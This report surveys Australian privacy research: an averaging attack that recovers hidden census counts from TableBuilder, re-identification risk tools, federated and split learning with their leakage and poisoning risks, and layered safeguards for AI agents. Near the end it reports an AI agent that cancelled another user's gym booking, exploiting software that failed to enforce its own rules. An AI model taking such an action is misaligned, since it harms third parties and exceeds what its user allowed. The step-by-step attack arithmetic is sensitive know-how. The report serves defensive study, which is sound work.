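The Opal team knew in advance which tables it would publish. Data is harder to protect when users can keep asking new questions. TableBuilder, an online tool from the Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS), lets people create their own tables from the census. It adds a small amount of noise within a fixed range to each count and hides very small counts. If two questions cover exactly the same people, it adds the same noise to both answers, so repeating a question reveals nothing new.

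Asghar and Kaafar found a way around this in *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms* (2019). Both had worked on Opal at Data61, but they wrote this paper at Macquarie University, so it isn't Data61 research.

The attack relies on random errors cancelling out. Suppose the noise is a whole number from −2 to 2, each equally likely. Its variance is (4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4)/5 = 2, so its standard deviation is √2, or 1.41. If an attacker averages 100 independent answers, the standard deviation of the average is 1.41/√100, or 0.14. Rounding the average to the nearest whole number then almost always gives the true count.

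The attacker gets independent answers by dividing the same group in different ways. Asghar's blog post *Averaging Attacks on TableBuilder* uses the example of men in the Sydney suburb of Redfern, divided into seven age brackets. The attacker asks how many are aged 10 to 59 and how many are 60 to 79, adds the answers, then does the same for ages 10 to 49 and 50 to 79. The true counts in each pair add up to the same total, but each count covers a different set of people and so has its own noise. Seven brackets can be split into two groups in 63 ways, and 12 brackets in 2,047 ways.

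Each split combines two noisy answers, so it takes 200 splits, or 400 questions, to reduce the standard deviation to 0.14. To find the number of men aged 70 to 79, the attacker calculates the total with and without that bracket and subtracts one from the other. This works even if TableBuilder hides the number for being small.

Asghar and Kaafar tested the attack on made-up data, using the same kind of algorithm as TableBuilder and noise from −2 to 2. With 100 questions per category, they recovered 104 of the 107 counts correctly. With 400, they recovered all 107, including six small counts that the algorithm had hidden. They also recovered 93 per cent of the counts in real data from the 1994 US census, with noise from −5 to 5 and 500 questions per age. For ethical reasons, they did not attack the Australian census.

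The researchers showed that stopping the attack requires noise that grows with the square root of the number of questions. Noise within a fixed range will eventually fail, no matter how the tool reuses it.

According to Asghar and Kaafar, the Bureau acknowledged that the attack applied to TableBuilder and told them it planned to limit the number of questions per user, give unregistered guests less detailed data and monitor how people used the tool. But in a public statement in March 2019, the Bureau called recent claims by academics "incorrect and alarmist" and said nobody could reconstruct the entire census through TableBuilder because the tool doesn't contain all of it (ABS, 2019). The paper demonstrated a narrower attack, which recovers hidden counts for a chosen characteristic. In a letter published the following month, the Bureau said it had worked with Kaafar's team and introduced measures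 to address the "theoretical vulnerability" (ABS, 2019).

Monitoring could catch someone who tries to recover all 107 categories, which would take more than 42,000 questions. An attacker who wants one hidden count needs only about 800 and would be harder to spot, especially if several users share the work. The Bureau seems to have kept its basic method, since Cameron (2023), in *Statistical modelling under differential privacy constraints*, described TableBuilder as adding a small amount of noise to every non-zero count and suppressing very small ones. The problem may not be limited to Australia. *Differential privacy and noisy confidentiality concepts for European population statistics* (2020) mentions claims that averaging attacks also threaten the method recommended for the European Union's 2021 censuses.

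### Measuring the risk or restricting access

Many agencies want to share individual records, not just counts. Data61 built the Re-identification Risk Ready Reckoner, or R4, to help them judge the risk that people could be re-identified. The software checks different combinations of facts that an attacker might know and shows which parts of a dataset are most at risk. The data's owner can then group values into broader categories or add noise, and measure the risk again. For example, replacing dates of birth with years of birth might greatly reduce the number of people who stand out. Data61 used R4 on the myki data. CSIRO's *Re-Identification Risk Quantification* also lists investigations of national medical billing data and Queensland government datasets that used R4 or the technology behind it.

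Data61 developed a similar tool, the Personal Information Factor, with governments, the Australian Computer Society and the Cyber Security Cooperative Research Centre. It considers several ways to attack a dataset, scores the dataset, and recommends changes if the score is above a chosen threshold. OpenGov Asia reported that the New South Wales government used an early version every day on its COVID-19 data before publishing it. People wanted to know when and where each case had occurred and how the person had probably caught the virus, but those details could help a neighbour recognise the patient.

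A score is only as reliable as its assumptions about what an attacker knows. The Melbourne researchers made this point in *The Limitations of De-Identification*, a paper they wrote for the Victorian regulator, OVIC. Australia's health department had published medical billing records for 10 per cent of the population, covering 1984 to 2014. The only personal details it kept were sex and year of birth, and many patients shared each combination. However, someone who knew the approximate dates of a few operations or births could single out one patient and see up to 30 years of their medical billing.

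The paper used the example of former prime minister Kevin Rudd to show why links between records matter. News reports said he had an aortic valve replacement in Brisbane in August 2011. A separate government table of totals shows one such operation in Queensland that month for a man in his age group. Finding that entry reveals nothing new about him, but if his records had been in the 10 per cent sample, the same operation would have identified them and exposed the rest of his billing history.

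The Melbourne researchers concluded that no treatment can both protect detailed individual records from a determined attacker and keep most of their research value. They recommended that researchers use such records in secure facilities with controlled access. They praised the Opal release, which published only totals.

CSIRO's guidance is more flexible. *The De-Identification Decision-Making Framework* (O'Keefe, Otorepec and colleagues, 2017) adapts a British guide for Australia. CSIRO produced it with the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, the national privacy regulator. It tells organisations to consider the data itself, who will have it, what other information those people can obtain, and what rules and security will apply. It states that useful data always carries some risk, and compares "de-identified" to "reinforced" in reinforced concrete, which is very unlikely to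 collapse but is not indestructible.

The two positions are closer than they first appear, since the regulator says in its foreword to the framework that open publication is suitable only for data that doesn't come from personal information or that has gone through an extremely robust process. They disagree mainly about whether anyone can measure the risk once data is public. Under the framework, organisations should make sure the risk is very low, but the Melbourne researchers say the risk is impossible to judge for detailed individual records because it depends on everything that anyone else might know.

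The myki and medical billing cases support the Melbourne view for long personal histories. A high score from a tool like R4 is good evidence that a dataset is unsafe, because the tool has found combinations of facts that would single people out, but a low score is weaker evidence of safety, since an attacker may know something that wasn't included in the analysis. These tools are therefore better for stopping an unsafe release, or for reducing risk in a secure facility, than for deciding that detailed records are safe to put online.

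## Federated learning and the engineering of trustworthy AI

Detailed records are hard to publish safely, but an organisation may be able to train a model on them without publishing them. In federated learning, which Google proposed in 2016, the raw data stays with its owners. Data61 researchers designed variants of the method, tested how much the values exchanged during training still revealed about the data, and wrote guidance for engineers who build such systems.

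### One round of federated averaging

Suppose two hospitals want to predict which patients will be back within a month. One has 100 patients and the other has 300, and their model has a single weight. A round of training has four steps:

1. A central server sends both hospitals the current shared weight, say 0.4.
2. Each hospital trains the model on its own patients. The first ends up with a weight of 0.2 and the second with 0.6.
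3. Each hospital sends its new weight to the server.
4. The server averages the two, giving each hospital influence in proportion to its number of patients:

(100 × 0.2 + 300 × 0.6) / 400 = 0.5

The server then sends out 0.5, and the next round begins. A real model may have millions of weights, and the server averages each one in the same way.

The records never leave the hospitals, but the updates depend on them. This is easiest to see in logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of a patient's details into a probability p. If the true outcome is y (1 or 0), one training step on a single patient changes each weight in proportion to

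(y − p) × the patient's value for that detail

Most such models also have a constant term, which changes in proportion to y − p alone. A server that receives this update can divide the other changes by the change in the constant to recover the patient's details exactly. Averaging over 300 patients hides individuals much better, but not perfectly. In *Can We Use Split Learning on 1D CNN Models*, Abuadbba, Kim and colleagues (2020) cited earlier research in which attackers used the updates for membership inference. They also warned that the server has no control over the participants' data, so a dishonest participant can plant a backdoor in the shared model.

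### Two organisations with records on the same people

Unlike the two hospitals, which hold the same kinds of facts about different people, a bank and an insurer may hold different facts about the same people, and could predict fraud or unpaid loans better together. *Private federated learning on vertically partitioned data* (Hardy, Henecka and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that Data61 built for this case. Only one of the two organisations knows the outcomes, and a third party, the coordinator, runs the training and holds the only decryption key. Under the threat model, all three are assumed to follow the procedure and never collude, but may try to learn what they can from the messages they receive.

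The organisations have no customer number in common, so they must match people by details such as name and date of birth without showing each other those details. Each organisation cuts the details into short overlapping pieces and uses a hash function, a formula that is hard to reverse, to turn the pieces into positions in a string of bits. The coordinator compares the strings. "Klara" contains the pairs kl, la, ar and ra, and "Clara" contains cl, la, ar and ra. They share three pairs, giving a similarity of 2 × 3 / (4 + 4), or 0.75, so records can match despite a misspelling. Hardy and colleagues warned that attackers may be able to decode the strings if the organisations choose weak settings or hash too few details.

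The coordinator pairs the most similar strings and tells each organisation how to reorder its rows. A match can be sensitive, since it might show that a bank's customer is also a clinic's patient. The coordinator therefore sends both organisations an encrypted list with a 1 for each matched row and a 0 for each unmatched one. The organisations can use it in calculations but cannot read it.

The encryption allows anyone to add two encrypted numbers, or to multiply an encrypted number by an ordinary one. Writing E(u) for the encrypted form of u,

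E(u) + E(v) = E(u + v) and v × E(u) = E(uv)

Nobody can multiply two encrypted numbers, however, and the usual loss for logistic regression contains a logarithm and an exponential. The team replaced it with a quadratic approximation. With outcomes coded as 1 and −1, each customer's contribution to the update of a weight is then

m × (s/4 − y/2) × x

where m is the 1 or 0 from the encrypted list, s is the weighted sum of everything known about the customer, y is the outcome and x is the fact to which the weight applies.

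Each organisation can compute its own part of s. Suppose the bank's part is 0.8, the insurer's is −0.4 and the outcome is 1. The bank calculates 0.8/4 − 1/2 = −0.3, multiplies it by the encrypted m, which is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and sends the result to the insurer. The insurer adds −0.1 times the encrypted m. The total is an encrypted −0.4 if the customer matched and an encrypted 0 if not, so unmatched rows contribute nothing, and neither organisation learns which rows they were. Each organisation then multiplies each customer's total by its own data on that customer and adds up the results for a batch. The coordinator decrypts only these sums, which are model updates. The team did not treat the updates as private, so the system does not protect against information leaking through them. The paper suggests adding differential privacy if that is a concern.

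The researchers tested the system on about 160,000 credit records, to which they added invented personal details with typing errors. Although about 1 per cent of the matches were wrong, the system's accuracy was about 88.5 per cent, within 0.1 percentage points of ordinary logistic regression on perfectly matched data. Accuracy is a poor measure here, because a model that gave every customer the more common outcome would have scored 93 per cent. A better measure is how often the model ranks a random customer with one outcome above a random customer with the other, which was about 80 per cent for both methods.

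It was also an easy test for matching errors. Cutting the share of common customers from 100 to 33 per cent made no difference either, which Hardy and colleagues attributed to the model being too simple to use so much data. They also proved that mixing up two people can do much more damage when their outcomes differ than when they match, and that the model still classifies clear-cut cases correctly. But in the worst case, the proof requires the number of errors to grow more slowly than the square root of the number of people. At a steady 1 per cent error rate, the number of errors grows faster than that, so the proof covers large datasets only if the people mixed up have very similar records.

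The main drawback is speed. The team estimated that encryption made the system about 100 times slower, and one pass through millions of rows took hours.

### SplitFed

Neural networks need far more computation than logistic regression, and a small medical device may be unable to train a whole network. Split learning divides the network between a client, which holds the data and computes only the first few layers, and a server. The two exchange intermediate values instead of raw data. However, clients have to take turns with the server, so most of them sit idle.

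Thapa, Chamikara and colleagues (2020), in *SplitFed*, let the clients work at the same time. The researchers, from Data61 and Lehigh University in the United States, added a second server for the averaging:

1. Every client runs its records through its own layers and sends the resulting values, with the correct labels, to the main server.
2. The main server runs the remaining layers, computes the loss and sends each client what it needs to adjust its layers.
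3. The clients adjust their layers and send the new weights to the second server, which averages them as in federated averaging.

In version 1, the main server also averages the changes to its own layers, while in version 2 it updates them one client at a time, in random order. The standard design gives the main server every label, which in a hospital might be a diagnosis. Thapa and colleagues described a variant in which the client also computes the last layers, so the labels stay with the client.

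They compared the methods on four public collections of images with five clients. HAM10000 contains photographs of skin lesions and Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing. These are the highest test accuracies in 200 rounds, in per cent:

| Data and model | SplitFed 1 | SplitFed 2 | Split | Federated | All data in one place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000, ResNet18 | 79.0 | 79.2 | 79.1 | 77.5 | 79.3 |
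| HAM10000, AlexNet | 70.5 | 74.9 | 73.8 | 75.0 | 80.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, LeNet | 89.6 | 90.4 | 90.4 | 91.9 | 92.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, AlexNet | 86.0 | 81.0 | 84.7 | 89.7 | 90.5 |
| CIFAR-10, LeNet | 62.6 | 63.8 | 62.7 | 69.4 | 72.1 |
| MNIST, AlexNet | 96.9 | 92.0 | 95.1 | 98.7 | 98.8 |
| MNIST, ResNet18 | 99.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 99.3 |

SplitFed's accuracy stayed within four percentage points of split learning's but was often lower than federated learning's. With the larger VGG16 model on CIFAR-10, federated learning reached about 67 per cent accuracy, but split learning and both versions of SplitFed failed to learn at all, for reasons the team did not establish.

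SplitFed's advantage was speed. With several clients, it finished a round four to six times faster than split learning and roughly matched or beat federated learning. However, the clients ran on a high-performance computing cluster, so the experiment reveals little about its speed on small devices.

SplitFed needs the same amount of communication as split learning. Whether this is less than federated learning needs depends on the number of clients. In each round, a client sends and receives this many numbers:

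federated learning: 2W

SplitFed: 2pq/K + 2bW

W is the number of weights in the whole model, b the share of them that the client holds, p the total number of records, q the number of values sent per record, and K the number of clients. For a model with 10 million weights, 5 per cent of them held by the client, and 10,000 records that each produce 10,000 values, federated learning transfers 20 million numbers per client. SplitFed transfers 41 million per client with five clients but 5 million with 50, because each client then processes fewer records.

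None of these results included privacy noise. When the team added it to the clients' training on MNIST, with a privacy budget of ε = 0.5, AlexNet's accuracy was about 78 per cent after 50 rounds, compared with 96.9 per cent in the longer test without noise. A second layer of noise, on the values sent to the main server, lowered accuracy to 64 per cent with a budget of 1 and 40 per cent with a budget of 0.5. Thapa and colleagues did not analyse in detail what this second layer guarantees, leaving that for later work.

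Other researchers have taken up the method, though use in research is a long way from use in a hospital. *Benchmark Evaluation of Federated Learning on Multi-organ Images* (2026) credits SplitFed as the first to combine federated and split learning, and notes that in split learning generally, where the network is cut affects both performance and privacy.

### What the heart signals gave away

Split learning protects patients only if the server can't reconstruct their data from the intermediate values. Thapa and colleagues considered such reconstruction highly unlikely when the client's part of the network is large enough, but admitted that the risk can be high when it is small. Thapa and co-author Seyit Camtepe also worked on the study by Abuadbba and colleagues, which tested a small network on heart signals. That study's team came from Data61, the Cyber Security Cooperative Research Centre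 and Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea.

The researchers trained a network to distinguish five types of heartbeat, using 26,490 heartbeats from a standard collection of electrocardiogram recordings. Its accuracy was 98.9 per cent whether or not it was split. The client's layers produced 16 channels of values for each heartbeat, which the researchers compared with the original signal in three ways. They plotted both and compared them by eye. They computed the distance correlation, which is 0 for independent signals and 1 for signals that match completely. They also used dynamic time warping, which stretches two signals to line them up and measures the remaining difference, so a value near zero means the signals are very similar.

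Some channels were recognisable as heartbeats. With two layers on the client's side, the most revealing channel had an average distance correlation of 0.89 with the original signal. This is a privacy risk because heart signals can reveal illness and even identify a person.

The first countermeasure was to give the client more layers. With eight layers, the highest correlation fell to 0.69, but time warping still showed that many channels were close to the original signal. The extra layers also reduced accuracy somewhat and gave the client more work, which split learning is supposed to avoid. The second countermeasure was to add Laplace noise to the values before sending them. At ε = 1 this hid the signal in every channel, but the network's accuracy in classifying heartbeats fell from 98.9 to 50 per cent.

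Abuadbba and colleagues concluded that split learning alone isn't enough to keep such data confidential. They tested only one kind of signal, and networks for images usually have more layers. But their measurements may understate the danger, because they compared each channel with the original separately. An attacker could train a model to reconstruct the heartbeat from all 16 channels together, so a low correlation in each channel would not prove that the signal was safe.

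### From experiments to design patterns

Engineers who want to use federated learning have to choose among hundreds of design proposals. *Architectural Patterns for the Design of Federated Learning Systems* (Lo, Lu and colleagues, 2021) organises them into 14 patterns, which are reusable solutions to common software engineering problems, each described with its benefits and drawbacks. The researchers, from Data61 and the University of New South Wales, drew on a review of 231 papers, as well as 22 later papers and 22 real-world applications.

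Their "secure aggregator" pattern addresses the leakage described above, where a curious server or an outsider can infer private data from the updates, and the risk that malicious participants send false updates. The proposed solution is cryptographic protocols in which each party learns only its own input and the final output. One technique is pairwise masking. In the hospital example, the first hospital's contribution to the average is 100 × 0.2 = 20 and the second's is 300 × 0.6 = 180. They agree on a secret random number, say 57. The first sends 20 + 57 = 77 and the second sends 180 − 57 = 123. The server adds these to get 200 and divides by 400 to get 0.5, as before, but never receives either hospital's own figure. With only two hospitals, each can still work out the other's figure from the total, so masking is more useful in larger groups.

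Lo and colleagues listed three drawbacks: encryption slows training, heavy protection can make the model less accurate, and a stolen key exposes the data. They did not discuss a fourth, which is that masking hides a poisoned update just as well as an honest one. Another pattern in the collection, the "model co-versioning registry", stores each participant's model so that the system's owner can trace who poisoned the shared one, but a server can't store individual models it can't access. An engineer may therefore have to choose between keeping participants' updates private from the server and protecting the shared model from poisoning.

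The same group turned the patterns into a template for a whole system, *FLRA* (Lo, Lu et al., 2021). It has nine mandatory components, including one that trains the local model and one that averages the results. All 14 patterns are optional, including the secure aggregator, so an engineer could follow the template and still send unprotected updates. The researchers supported the design with published studies, industry examples and their own project experience, but did not evaluate it by building a system and attacking it.

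Liming Zhu, later acting head of Data61, co-wrote both papers. He and Qinghua Lu also helped write *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022), which applies the same approach to AI systems in general. It starts from the view that ethical principles without practical guidance leave engineers with little "beyond truisms". It sorts patterns into governance, development process and product features. *Responsible-AI-by-Design* (2022) had already begun to collect patterns of the third kind. Security and privacy can come up in all three. For example, a hospital's board might decide who is responsible for a data leak, its engineers might write a threat model before they start, and the finished system might keep records on the hospital's own computers.

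By January 2023, the catalogue had 63 patterns: 24 for governance, 17 for process and 22 for products. *Developing Responsible Chatbots for Financial Services* (2023) applied them to chatbots, but this worked example does not show that a bank has adopted the catalogue. The "known uses" listed with each federated learning pattern are not evidence of adoption either. For the secure aggregator, they include Google's SecAgg protocol, which dates from 2017, four years before the pattern, so in this case the guidance followed industry practice.

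### Safeguards for AI agents

CSIRO's more recent guidance deals with AI agents, systems that receive a goal and work out how to reach it. In CSIRO's *The decades‑old ‘AI alignment problem’ has finally become a reality* (2026), Zhu described an agent that an Australian user had asked to book gym classes. When the user wanted to move up a waiting list, the agent cancelled another person's reservation, having found that the booking software did not enforce its own rules. Nobody had attacked the agent or poisoned its training data.

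Zhu argued that safety can't depend on a single AI becoming perfectly trustworthy. CSIRO proposes combining software rules, cybersecurity controls, monitoring, reversible actions, human approval for critical steps and AI supervisors that check an agent's plans. In the gym example, a supervisor might detect the cancellation in the agent's plan. If it didn't, the booking software could block one customer from cancelling another's place, and if that failed too, the gym could restore the reservation.

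The layers help more if they fail in different cases. Three independent checks that each miss 10 per cent of harmful actions would together miss only 0.1 per cent, but if all three miss the same actions, the figure is still 10 per cent. Zhu's plan to compare different sources of evidence is therefore sensible, though an attacker who knows all the layers may look for an action that passes every one. The article introduces the combination with the words "we envisage" and reports no test of it.

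The Department of Industry, Science and Resources names Zhu as Australia's representative on the expert advisory panel for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and CSIRO's biography lists contributions to international AI standards and Australia's safety guidance. These roles don't show that any standard has adopted Data61's patterns.

CSIRO has also worked with the Australian AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests new models, supports regulators and helps shape how Australia develops and governs AI. Zhu wrote that CSIRO researchers were working with the institute on "one aspect of this broader challenge", but did not specify which. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre for automated decision-making, reported that the institute was working with CSIRO on alignment.
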